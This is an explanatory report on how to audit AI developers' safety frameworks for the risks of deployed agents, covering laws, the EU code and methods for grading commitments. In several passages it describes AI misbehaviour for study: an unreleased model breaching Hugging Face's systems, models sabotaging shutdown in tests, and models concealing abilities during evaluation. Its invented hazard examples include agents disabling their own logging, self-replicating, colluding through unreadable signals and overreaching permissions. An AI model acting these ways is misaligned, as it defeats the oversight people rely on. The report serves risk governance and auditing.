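# Auditing AI developers' safety policies for the risks of deployed agents

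## What safety frameworks contain and what agents change

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer publishes how it will identify, assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other developers have one, under different names. Outsiders can audit a framework to judge how much protection it offers, checking sentence by sentence what it obliges the company to do, whether that would be enough, and whether the company does it. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by taking actions with tools, with little human direction. Audits have become harder since developers began deploying agents, because many frameworks took shape when the main worry was what a model might tell someone.

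Most frameworks cover risk identification, risk assessment, mitigation and governance, though their layouts differ. The chapters of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) roughly follow that order. Google first names the areas where it thinks severe harm is most likely to arise: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber attacks; harmful manipulation; and a combined area for automated AI research and misalignment (a model acting on aims its developer did not intend). For each area, it identifies the main foreseeable paths to severe harm, then defines a "Critical Capability Level", the minimal set of abilities a model would need to cause that harm. The general term for such a level is a capability threshold.

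Next, before a new model's first external release, Google runs early warning evaluations, its term for tests designed around those harm scenarios. It sets alert thresholds slightly below the critical level so that a model does not cross that level unnoticed between rounds of testing. If a model does reach the critical level, Google applies two kinds of safeguard. Security measures protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft, and deployment measures such as safety training and monitoring limit what the model does in use. Google then assesses the remaining risk. For a critical level, it draws on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe in a given use.

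Governance covers who decides, who checks the decision and how the document changes. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group approves the descriptions of how harm might occur. Anthropic (2026) describes in its public version history giving its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, the power to approve the company's choice of outside reviewers.

Safety frameworks usually tie assessment to mitigation through a conditional promise that if a model has a certain capability, the developer will have a certain safeguard in place. For example, under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), if a model can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats, OpenAI will not deploy it until safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, quotes this example in its survey *Common Elements of Frontier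 AI Safety Policies* (2025). "Counterfactual" here means help beyond what the novice could get from the tools of 2021. OpenAI calls this threshold High. A higher threshold, Critical, requires safeguards even during development. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that it had designated a model Critical for the first time, for its cybersecurity capabilities. Given the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

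All twelve policies in METR's survey had some deployment safeguards and some language on accountability, but only nine had capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting deployment and eight had conditions for halting development.

### Where frameworks came from and which ones apply now

METR introduced the idea of safety frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic released the first one that September. In May 2024, at the AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks as part of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. By December 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed twelve companies that had published one: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. At least eight of the twenty signatories had therefore published nothing that METR counted. Bengio, Clare and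 colleagues (2026) also count twelve companies in the *International AI Safety Report*, but their figure covers those that published or updated a framework during 2025. They add that most of these efforts remain voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun writing some of the practices into law.

Developers revise these texts often, so an auditor has to establish which version applies. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is at version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026, the ninth version in under three years. Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on a page it updated on 2 December. Google DeepMind's framework is at version 3.1, from 17 April 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+*, found no newer edition in late September. In October, Google was still assessing a new model against "tracked" capability levels, a lower tier of thresholds that version 3.1 introduced.

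OpenAI's position is less settled. Version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, from 15 April 2025, still appears to be in force, but OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) that it would revise the document. In late September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still "working on a framework" to codify its newer safeguards for training.

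Several other kinds of document are easy to confuse with a framework. A system card describes one model. Google's equivalent is a safety and security report. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers the framework's risk areas one by one for that model, with sections on test results, outside testing and resistance to jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions). In a risk report, the developer argues about how much danger its models pose at a given date with their safeguards in place. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, contains a chain of numbered claims, beginning with the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and a section on how the argument might fail. A usage policy sets out what customers may not do with the model.

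An audit starts with the framework because it contains most of the developer's commitments. System cards and risk reports mainly provide evidence about whether the developer kept them. A developer may have more than one framework. OpenAI (2026) published a second one in May to show how its practices line up with new legal requirements, but said the Preparedness Framework was still "the foundation" of its approach.

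### What agents change

No definition of "agent" is generally accepted. *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), a public database of deployed agents, uses four properties drawn from earlier research: an agent can reach a goal without being told exactly how, affects the world with little or no human mediation, behaves as if it were pursuing a particular objective, and can plan a long task and carry it out step by step. In practice an agent is usually a language model plus "scaffolding", the surrounding software that gives it memory and access to tools such as a web browser. Agentic deployment means putting agents to work on real systems, either for customers or inside the developer. Internal deployment means the developer's own use of a model, often before its public release.

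The most basic change is that agents can cause harm directly. A person usually has to act on a chatbot's output to cause harm, such as by running malicious code it wrote, whereas an agent can hack a website itself. Many of the thresholds that companies write measure "uplift", the extra help that a model gives to a person who already means harm. Google's threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for example, concerns uplift to "low to medium resourced actors". A threshold of this kind does not cover damage that an agent does without anyone asking for it.

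METR's survey also lists the dangers each policy covered in late 2025, and the coverage leaned heavily toward human misuse. Eleven of the twelve policies covered chemical or biological weapons. Only five (those of Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Microsoft and xAI) named misalignment, loss of control, autonomous replication or advanced autonomy. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably constrain, correct or stop what AI systems do. The count slightly understates what OpenAI and Anthropic covered. OpenAI's thresholds included what a system "might be able to do on its own", and Anthropic's policy called for a written case about the risks of misaligned models once its threshold for automated AI research was crossed. Since then, Anthropic has added a separate entry for misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and OpenAI has included a risk tier for loss of control in its *Frontier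 Governance Framework*, which it wrote with legal requirements in mind.

Agents can also do harm before anyone outside the company has access to them, so checks made only at release come too late to prevent it. Google's framework requires deployment safeguards to reduce misuse risk only for external deployment. For its AI research thresholds, the requirement also covers "high-risk internal deployment", but not further development. Anthropic thinks the near-term danger of sabotage by misaligned AI is greatest inside AI companies, where models could manipulate their successors' training and the evidence about their own safety. In its August risk report, it rated catastrophic harm from external use as unlikely compared with harm from internal use, at least for the forms of misalignment it considered.

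Models in training or evaluation are an awkward case because they may run code and use tools without being deployed in the ordinary sense. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) describes how an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI later disclosed that it had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and its largest training runs, and had not monitored every run that used tools. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treated research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages, each with its own safeguards.

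A developer can also run thousands of copies of one model at once. If an agent does something dangerous in one out of every 10,000 tasks, a test of 1,000 tasks would miss the behavior about nine times in ten, but it would occur about a hundred times a day at a company running a million tasks daily. Copies also interact. One agent's output becomes another's input, so errors can spread, and copies of the same model probably miss the same problems, which makes them less reliable at checking each other. The thresholds for automated research come closest to addressing groups of agents. Anthropic asks whether its models could replace its entire research and engineering staff at competitive cost, and Google asks the same about any single team. These thresholds measure what a group of agents can produce but do not address what might go wrong among its members.

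Human review may also be too slow. In the monitoring system that OpenAI described in August 2026, automated detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (roughly, every word fragment) it generates and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. For the gravest alerts, the system pages staff, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Under these targets, an agent could run for about an hour before staff pause it. That may be quick for corporate incident response, but software can do a great deal in an hour. The protection that human oversight offers therefore depends on what happens to the agent while staff are deciding. Monitoring at this level also takes a lot of computing power, which OpenAI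 puts at roughly 20% of the computing power being monitored.

Auditing a safety policy requires that one exist, and many agents may not have one. In February 2025, Casper and colleagues published a catalogue of 67 agents, current to the end of 2024. Thirteen of them (19.4%) had a public safety policy. Five had published internal safety evaluations and six had external ones, whereas 47 had public documentation and 33 had public code. Companies made 49 of the 67, so even if all thirteen agents with policies were commercial, about three-quarters of the commercial agents had none.

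The researchers counted safety or responsibility policies of any kind, which is a looser test than having a safety framework. But they may have missed some policies, because they relied on public information and developers' replies, and only 36% of developers replied. The figures describe the 2024 market and are too old to represent the market in December 2026, but they do point to a division of responsibility that persists. The company that builds an agent is often not the company that trained its model. The model's developer may have a detailed framework, while the firm that chooses the agent's tools and decides what it can access has nothing comparable.

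### Testing, compliance, adequacy and auditing

Testing, compliance and auditing are different things, though people often use the words interchangeably. Testing a model means finding out what it can do or tends to do, such as Astra's ability to find unknown security flaws. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often tell test settings apart from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. Even a perfect test would only establish facts about the model, leaving open whether the developer's policy is any good.

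Compliance is whether a developer does what it has said it will do. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its own policy and found minor lapses. It had completed a round of evaluations three days after the required three-month interval ended, and some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk, and it lengthened the interval to six months.

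A framework is adequate if following it would keep the risk acceptable. The same episode shows why adequacy and compliance need to be assessed separately. Anthropic broke its rule by testing three days late, quite possibly without causing any harm. With a six-month interval, it could comply far more easily, but a clean record would not show that six months is short enough when models improve this fast. A developer can comply fully with a framework that requires very little, and can improve its compliance record by weakening its commitments.

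An audit systematically examines a policy against a stated standard. It may cover what tests show about the model, whether the company kept to its statements, and whether those statements are sufficient, though many audits cover less. Someone who has only the published text can judge whether the statements are sufficient, but needs records, access or a public incident to say much about compliance. The runs that OpenAI left unmonitored could be a failure of compliance or a failure of the framework itself. If the framework required monitoring for those runs, OpenAI did not comply; otherwise the fault was in the framework, and OpenAI may have kept every promise it made.

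## Choosing the documents, the hazards and the standard

Before reading a policy closely, an auditor should decide which documents to count, which hazards the policy has to cover, and which standard to judge it by. Each choice can change the result, and an auditor who has already read the text may be tempted to choose whatever supports their conclusion. Writing the choices down first, with reasons, lets other people repeat the audit or dispute it.

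### Which documents count

The narrow option is to audit only the framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) does this with twelve companies' frameworks, for SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI developers' risk management.

One reason for the narrow option is that the framework is the company's formal commitment. In California, the state can now seek a penalty from a large developer that breaks its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what would count as a violation. A company has no similar obligation to repeat for its next model what it reports doing in a system card. The narrow option also makes comparisons between companies fairer. Some developers publish hundreds of pages about a model and others only a few, so an audit that credited all of it would partly measure how much each company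 publishes.

However, the framework may not contain the most important material. Under the EU's code of practice for AI developers, for example, the framework needs only a "high-level description" of the company's processes. The detailed argument for why a particular model's risk is acceptable goes into a separate report on that model. A company may also split its commitments between two frameworks, as OpenAI does. Someone who audited only its Preparedness Framework would miss the risk tier for loss of control in the other one and wrongly record a gap.

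*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) took the broader approach. It went through a draft of the EU code measure by measure and collected relevant excerpts from the companies' public documents. This is a better way to learn what companies do, but makes it harder to tell which practices a company has committed to continuing.

An auditor could answer many questions by reading a developer's internal procedures, but outsiders rarely see them. Even the published framework may be incomplete. Under California law, developers may redact trade secrets and security details if they describe what kind of material they removed and why. Companies that sign the EU code give regulators the full framework but may publish only a summary. An auditor should therefore record "not published" separately from "absent".

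A reasonable compromise is to grade only the framework, or both frameworks if there are two, and to use everything else as evidence. If a system card describes a safeguard that the framework never mentions, the auditor notes the safeguard but gives the framework no credit for it.

The auditor also has to specify the version and date of each policy. The column headings in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), a table comparing companies' frameworks, identify Anthropic's policy as version 2.2 of May 2025 and Google DeepMind's as version 3.0 of September 2025. Both companies have since replaced those versions, and readers can tell from the headings that they shouldn't apply the findings to the current texts.

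Dates matter even more for compliance, because the relevant text is the one in force when the company acted. Anthropic ran evaluations three days late that would have been on time under the six-month interval it later adopted. Saving a copy of the text also helps, since a company can edit a web page at any time.

### Which hazards the policy has to cover

If an auditor takes the list of risks from the policy itself, the policy will nearly always look complete. The list has to come from somewhere else, and three sources cover most of the risks from agents.

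The *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio and colleagues sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions (including unreliability and loss of control) and systemic risks. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, concentrates on failures that arise when agents interact. The third source, the *Agentic AI Risk-Management Standards Profile* from the University of California, Berkeley, extends a voluntary risk management guide from NIST, the US standards agency, to cover agents. Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy*, a critical review of the profile, lists the profile's main hazards as subversion of oversight, self-replication, collusion and misinformation that spreads from agent to agent.

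Combining the three gives eight hazards. The examples are invented.

- Misuse: a criminal gives an agent a list of companies, and the agent breaks into their networks and copies customer records.
- Unreliable action: an agent that is supposed to delete old test data misreads a folder name and wipes a live customer database.
- Exceeding permissions: an agent sent to fix one bug finds an administrator's password in a log file and uses it to change other systems.
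- Evading oversight: an agent switches off the logging of its own work because logging slows the task down.
- Resisting shutdown or self-replicating: by the time staff stop an agent, it has started a copy of itself on a rented server.
- Collusion: an agent that reviews code approves another agent's flawed work because the two have come to exchange signals that people cannot read.
- Cascading errors: a research agent invents a sales figure, and twenty other agents use it in forecasts and orders before anyone checks it.
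- Overloaded oversight: agents send so many requests for approval that staff start approving them unread.

The list leaves out slower effects such as job losses. Bengio and colleagues class these as systemic, and a single company's safety framework could do little about them.

The evidence for the eight hazards is uneven. Bengio and colleagues report growing evidence that criminals and state-linked groups use AI in real cyberattacks. For resistance to shutdown, the Stanford Law School review reports that the Berkeley profile cites tests in which models sabotaged the shutdown mechanism 79 times out of 100. That figure comes from an experiment and does not show how often agents do this in ordinary work. Reid and colleagues acknowledge gaps in the published evidence on failures among groups of agents. All eight hazards should still stay on the list, because a company's silence about a hazard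 is informative even when nobody knows how likely the hazard is.

An auditor also has to ask how much the developer could do about each hazard. Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings. In the first, one organization governs every agent in the system. In the second, several organizations run agents under shared rules. In the third, agents interact on the open internet with no central authority, and a single company can't apply many of the useful controls.

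A developer that uses its own agents on its own systems is in the first setting, so auditors can fairly expect it to make commitments on all eight hazards. It has much less control when a customer's agent interacts with a stranger's agent online, but it can still commit to testing its models for such encounters. It therefore helps to record, for each hazard, whether the policy covers internal deployment, customers' use or both.

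### The state laws

An auditor can judge a safety policy against laws, risk management practice from other dangerous industries, or guidance written specifically for agents. These three kinds of standard differ in what a policy has to contain, in whether they cover internal deployment, and in whether the auditor tests the policy's adequacy or only checks that it exists and that the company follows it.

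AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the first of the state laws. Its framework rules apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Such a developer must write, publish and comply with a framework that describes how it approaches ten matters:

1. using national and international standards and industry best practice
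2. setting and assessing thresholds for dangerous capabilities
3. applying mitigations based on those assessments
4. reviewing the mitigations before deploying a model or using it extensively inside the company
5. having third parties assess the risks and the mitigations
6. updating the framework
7. securing unreleased model weights
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
9. governing all this internally
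10. managing catastrophic risk from internal use, including from models that get around oversight

SB 53 therefore covers internal deployment explicitly, in the fourth and tenth items, but the public learns less about it than about external deployment. The statute defines "deploying" a model as making it available to a third party, and developers must publish a report on a model only when they deploy it in this sense. For internal use, the developer sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any risk assessment, normally every three months, and those summaries are exempt from public records requests.

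The statute's definition of catastrophic risk is also narrower than the list of eight hazards. A single incident would have to contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model would also have to do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft or extortion without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user. An agent that wipes a database by mistake probably falls outside this definition however large the loss, and so do many small failures whose combined damage exceeds $1 billion.

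SB 53 requires a developer to describe its approach and follow it, but sets no level of risk that the approach must achieve. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can seek it.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a November report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends the reasoning behind this design. Legislators may lock in bad rules if they act too early and leave people exposed if they wait. SB 53 trusts companies to design their own practices but gives public bodies the means to check their claims, which is meant to produce evidence for better rules later. The report treats the level of detail in frameworks as a choice California makes in implementing the law. An auditor who uses SB 53 as the standard therefore has to decide how much detail is enough, and should state the answer openly.

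New York and Illinois copied the ten items almost word for word, including the two on internal use. The main difference in New York's version, the RAISE Act, is that a developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each matter, while California requires it to describe only how it "approaches" them (New York State Assembly, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026). A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can also write rules to implement the act.

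New York's governor signed the amendment to the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

Illinois' governor signed the state's frontier AI law in early July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) reports that its maximum penalties are the same as those in New York's law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the duties to have a framework and to undergo audits do not begin until 1 January 2028.

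Illinois requires a yearly audit by an independent third party, which Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, identify as the first such requirement in any state. Under the bill text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor reports whether the developer "has substantially complied" and assesses its internal controls. Because this is still a test of compliance, a company with a thin framework that touches on all ten matters could pass every year.

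The lawyers disagree about whether the three laws amount to a de facto national standard, as Davis Wright Tremaine believes, or a patchwork, as Levi and colleagues do. For the contents of a framework, the national-standard view seems closer to the truth because the ten items match, although New York's phrase "in detail" could matter a great deal if its regulator enforces it.

### The EU Code of Practice

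The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary way for developers to show that they meet the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter is more demanding about frameworks than the state laws are. For each major risk, a company that signs must normally define tiers based on what a model can do. The tiers have to be measurable, and at least one must lie beyond anything the model has reached. The framework must also include:

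- the safeguards that each tier would require
- an estimate of when the company will have a model that passes the highest tier reached so far
- the points in a model's life that trigger extra testing
- who is responsible for what
- whether governments or other outsiders have a say in decisions to proceed

The company then has to justify how its tiers keep the risk acceptable. It must add a safety margin for problems such as weak testing and safeguards that people get around, and it may go ahead only if it finds the risk acceptable.

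The code treats adequacy and compliance as separate questions. The company must assess whether its framework suits the risks of its models, now and over the next twelve months, and whether it has kept to the framework. It must do this at least once a year after a model goes on the market, and sooner if there is reason for concern.

The weakness is that the company carries out this assessment itself. It also sets its own level of acceptable risk, although it must set this in advance, according to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. The Commission's AI Office can check the result, but the people who led the drafting were worried about the office's capacity. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 staff.

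The code only partly covers internal deployment. The rule about going ahead applies to developing and using a model as well as selling it, and companies must tell the AI Office how they use a model to build, oversee or evaluate other models. The code also requires security against insider threats from AI models themselves, including a model that copies its own weights out of storage. But companies must do a full risk assessment only before a model goes on the market and at certain later updates, and it is unsettled how far the AI Act applies to a model that never goes on sale.

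The European Commission points to several passages of the code that deal with agents. One lists safeguards such as identification for agents and special communication protocols, but only as examples, so a company can sign the code and use none of them.

The Commission has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) lists requests for information, access to models and recalls among these powers. Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the Commission can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Any fine would be for breaching the act, since the code is voluntary.

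### Standards from other industries and for agents

Campos and colleagues (2025) adapted risk management from fields such as aviation, nuclear power and banking to AI. As Stelling and colleagues summarize this approach, a framework has four parts. Risk identification covers known risks, a search for unknown ones, and models of how each risk leads to harm. Risk analysis starts from a risk tolerance, which is the largest risk the company will accept, stated as likelihood and severity. Risk treatment specifies the safeguards in advance, and governance establishes who decides and who checks.

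The company turns its risk tolerance into pairs of measurable thresholds. A "key risk indicator" measures how dangerous the situation is, and a "key control indicator" measures how well the safeguards work. Once the risk indicator crosses its threshold, the control indicator has to meet the matching threshold. If the company cannot meet it, it pauses development or deployment.

Suppose a company's agents attempt a break-in about 100 times a day, the rate in the earlier example of a million daily tasks, and the company's risk tolerance is one undetected attempt a month. Its monitors can then miss only one of about 3,000 attempts a month, so the control indicator is a detection rate of about 99.97%. A monitor that catches 99% of attempts would miss about 30 a month.

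This standard tests adequacy most directly, because the company has to show why its safeguards keep the risk within a stated limit. The numbers needed to show this are hard to get. Aviation and nuclear power developed their safety practices by learning from accidents, but Stelling and colleagues point out that some AI harms could be too large or irreversible for that. They add that a model might conceal dangerous abilities during tests, which would make the risk indicator misleadingly low.

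Stelling and colleagues turned the approach into 65 criteria, but they scored only whether commitments were present, not how good they were, so a company could score well with badly chosen thresholds. The approach covers internal deployment mainly through security measures against a model copying itself out and through the commitment to pause development. It describes deployment safeguards mostly as protection against misuse.

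The Berkeley profile is much more specific about agents. Its recommendations include:

- grading an agent's autonomy from L0 to L5
- giving each agent only the access its role needs
- setting checkpoints for human review, triggered for instance by the time an agent has run unsupervised or by a request outside its scope
- providing both automatic and manual shutdown

These controls apply to a running agent whether the developer or a customer is using it. But an auditor has to turn each one into a question, such as whether the company commits to limiting its own agents' access, because the controls were not designed as a template for a developer's framework.

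Stanford Law School's review argues that several of these controls would fail. One objection is that checkpoints come after the agent has made the decisions that matter. This is a fair criticism of checkpoints triggered by elapsed time, but less so of those triggered by a request outside the agent's scope, which a person can review before the agent gets access.

The objection about shutdown is stronger. An agent may already have handed work to other agents, and stopping the first one does not stop the rest. The review promotes a rival catalogue of 48 controls, which is a conflict of interest, but the objection holds without that catalogue. An auditor can use the profile to find controls missing from a policy, but not to establish that the controls present would work.

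### One statement under six standards

The following statement is invented but fairly typical: "Before staff use a new model extensively inside the company, our safety team will review its test results and add monitoring as appropriate."

| Standard | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Passes | Describes a review before extensive internal use |
| New York's RAISE Act | Doubtful | Gives no detail about the tests or the monitoring |
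| Illinois' act | Passes | Same wording as California, but from 2028 an outside auditor checks that the reviews happen |
| EU Code of Practice | Fails | No measurable tier, no safety margin, and no rule that bad results stop the use |
| Campos and colleagues | Fails | No risk tolerance, no thresholds and no commitment to pause |
| Berkeley profile | Mostly fails | Requires human review, but only once, with no limits on access and no means of shutdown |

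The failures are provisional, because no single sentence could contain everything the stricter standards require and the missing thresholds may be elsewhere in the policy. The auditor therefore notes what is missing and looks for it in the rest of the policy.

The meaning of "as appropriate" also depends on the document. The EU code defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk, so a regulator could object to monitoring that was too weak. When a company's own policy uses the phrase without defining it, the company decides what is appropriate.

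For deployed agents, it makes sense to use two standards and report the verdicts separately. The law that applies to the company sets out what it has to do. The approach of Campos and colleagues is better for judging whether that is enough, with the Berkeley controls added where it covers little about agents. The sample statement passes under California law and fails under the approach of Campos and colleagues, and both verdicts are correct. An auditor who published only the first verdict could leave readers believing that the company's agents are safe, when the audit had found only that the company described a review.

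## Splitting a policy into statements and grading how firmly each one binds

The invented sentence about staff using a new model promises that the company will review the test results and that it will add monitoring "as appropriate". Only the promise to review is firm, because the company could add no monitoring and still keep its word. A single grade for the whole sentence would be wrong for one of the two promises. The close reading therefore begins by splitting the policy into statements that each make one claim or one commitment.

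### From sentences to statements

A good rule is to split a sentence wherever the company could keep one part and break another. In its Preparedness Framework, for example, OpenAI promises to "track and appropriately investigate" reported breaches of the policy and, where reports are substantiated, to take "appropriate and proportional corrective action". This splits into three commitments. OpenAI has to track the reports, but it can decide how thoroughly to investigate them, and it has to take corrective action only if it accepts that a report was right. Each condition has to stay with the commitment it modifies, because leaving it out makes the commitment look firmer than it is.

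Policies also state the same rule more than once. The Preparedness Framework has at least four versions of the rule that a model with High capability needs safeguards before deployment, and only one requires the safeguards to be "robust and effective". Counting each version separately would inflate the number of firm commitments, so it is better to log the rule once and note how the wording varies.

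The next step is to sort the statements into descriptions, claims and commitments. A description explains how something is organized, such as who sits on the Safety Advisory Group. A claim asserts something that could turn out to be false, such as OpenAI's statement in April 2025 that it had no models with Critical capability. A commitment says that the company will do something.

Expectations can be mistaken for commitments. OpenAI wrote that "we expect to further update" the framework before any model reached the Critical level. In September 2026 it designated Astra Critical, apparently with the April 2025 version still in force. An auditor who had logged the expectation as a commitment would have wrongly recorded a broken promise.

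Sentences in the present tense are harder to sort. "We run in-scope models through frontier capability evaluations" could be a description of current practice or a promise to continue it. One workable rule is to call such a sentence a commitment if skipping the evaluations on the next model would count as breaking the policy.

For each commitment, the auditor then records who acts, what triggers the action, what the company will do, by when, and what evidence would show that it had done so. Here are four commitments from the Preparedness Framework:

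| What OpenAI will do | Who acts | Trigger | By when | Evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Have safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk | The Safety Advisory Group assesses them; OpenAI's leadership decides | A model reaches High capability | Before deployment | An internal Safeguards Report and some published information | Firm |
| Halt further development | Not stated | A model reaches Critical capability before OpenAI has specified safeguards for that level | Not stated, presumably at once | Not stated | Firm |
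| Publish the scope and results of its testing | OpenAI | A "major" deployment | Not stated | The publication itself, possibly redacted | Firm |
| Work with outsiders to stress-test safeguards | OpenAI | OpenAI deems it warranted, and good testers are available | Not stated | Not stated | Discretionary |

To grade a statement, the auditor can ask whether the company could do nothing when the situation arises and still truthfully say that it had kept the statement. Searching the text for "will" and "may" is not enough. The sentence about outside testers, for example, uses "will", but OpenAI can avoid the duty by never deeming such testing warranted.

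A column heading can also affect how firmly a statement binds. The instruction to halt development appears in a column that OpenAI labels "safeguard guidelines", and a reader could argue that guidelines bind less firmly than rules. In another table, OpenAI says it will "require" a report on misalignment safeguards in some cases, but the column heading is "Potential response". Copying either sentence into a spreadsheet without its heading would be a mistake.

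A statement can also be graded as firmly binding and still commit the developer to little. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected that the sections on safeguards generally don't specify a level of assurance, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment". OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently" minimize the risk, but OpenAI itself decides what is sufficient.

A dispute in February 2026 showed why the trigger deserves the most care. OpenAI announced on its page for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, that this was its first launch treated as High in cybersecurity, "activating the associated safeguards". Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused the company of deploying the model without the misalignment safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI replied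 that a model needs those safeguards only if it combines High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to operate independently over extended periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy and called the framework's wording "ambiguous".

In the framework, the phrase "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy appears in the column that describes the risk, and the column that lists the safeguards has no such condition. So on a plain reading, the Midas Project has the better case about autonomy. But the safeguards column requires protection against misalignment only for "large-scale internal deployment", so releasing the model to customers would not by itself have triggered that requirement. An auditor filling in the trigger column in April 2025 would have found both problems ten months before anyone argued about them.

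### Affordance analysis

"Firm" and "discretionary" are coarse grades. Affordance analysis has six grades and also covers whom a rule binds. The sociologist Jenny Davis defines an affordance as the way a technology's features affect what people can do with it and what it does to them. The psychologist J. J. Gibson introduced the concept in 1979 to describe how living things relate to their surroundings, and designers later adopted it.

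Davis wanted to describe how hard an object pushes people. In a 2015 post on The Society Pages, a sociology site, Davis credits the idea to a student who asked how a wooden privacy fence differs from a rope around a property. The post proposed four verbs for describing such differences: request, demand, allow and encourage. In these terms, both barriers keep people out, but the fence demands that they stay off and the rope only requests it. Davis and Chouinard (2016), in *Theorizing Affordances*, added discourage and refuse.

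Requests and demands are "bids" that an object places on its users. On an online form, a required field is a demand and an optional one is a request. "Encourage", "discourage" and "refuse" describe how the object responds to something the user already wants to do, while "allow" is neutral. The policy examples in this table are invented.

| Verb | Meaning | Example in a safety policy |
|---|---|---|
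| Request | Pushes toward an action that people can easily skip | Teams should consult the safety group before a launch |
| Demand | Makes one action a condition of another | No launch without a signed safety report |
| Encourage | Makes an action easy and appealing | Models below a threshold get approval within a day |
| Discourage | Makes an action harder or less appealing | Anyone who asks for more tests must justify the delay in writing |
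| Refuse | Blocks an action | The safety group cannot delay a launch |
| Allow | Leaves an action open without pushing either way | Teams may hire outside testers |

The method considers both the verbs and the people they apply to. Kozlowska (2021), in *How Artifacts Afford*, a summary of Davis's book, explains that the same object may request something of one person and demand it of another, depending on three conditions: perception (what people know about the object), dexterity (whether they have the skill to use it), and cultural and institutional legitimacy (their standing within institutions such as a workplace). Davis said in an interview with Laddapong (2021), *Jenny L. Davis on her book, How Artifacts Afford*, that the analyst asks "for whom does the technology request and for whom does it demand?"

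For a safety policy, the conditions become fairly practical questions. Suppose a rule requires engineers to stop a training run after a serious alert. An auditor would ask whether the engineer on duty has read the rule and can tell a serious alert from a trivial one, and whether managers would back someone who stopped an expensive run for a false alarm. The auditor can rarely answer any of these questions from the published text.

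### The affordance study of OpenAI's framework

Coggins, Saeri and four colleagues, including Davis, applied the method to OpenAI's April 2025 framework in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices* (September 2025). They first compared the framework's scope with the MIT AI Risk Repository, which sorts more than 1,600 risks from the literature into 24 categories. They then coded what the framework requests, allows and so on for the chief executive or their designee, the Safety Advisory Group, and the board's Safety and Security Committee.

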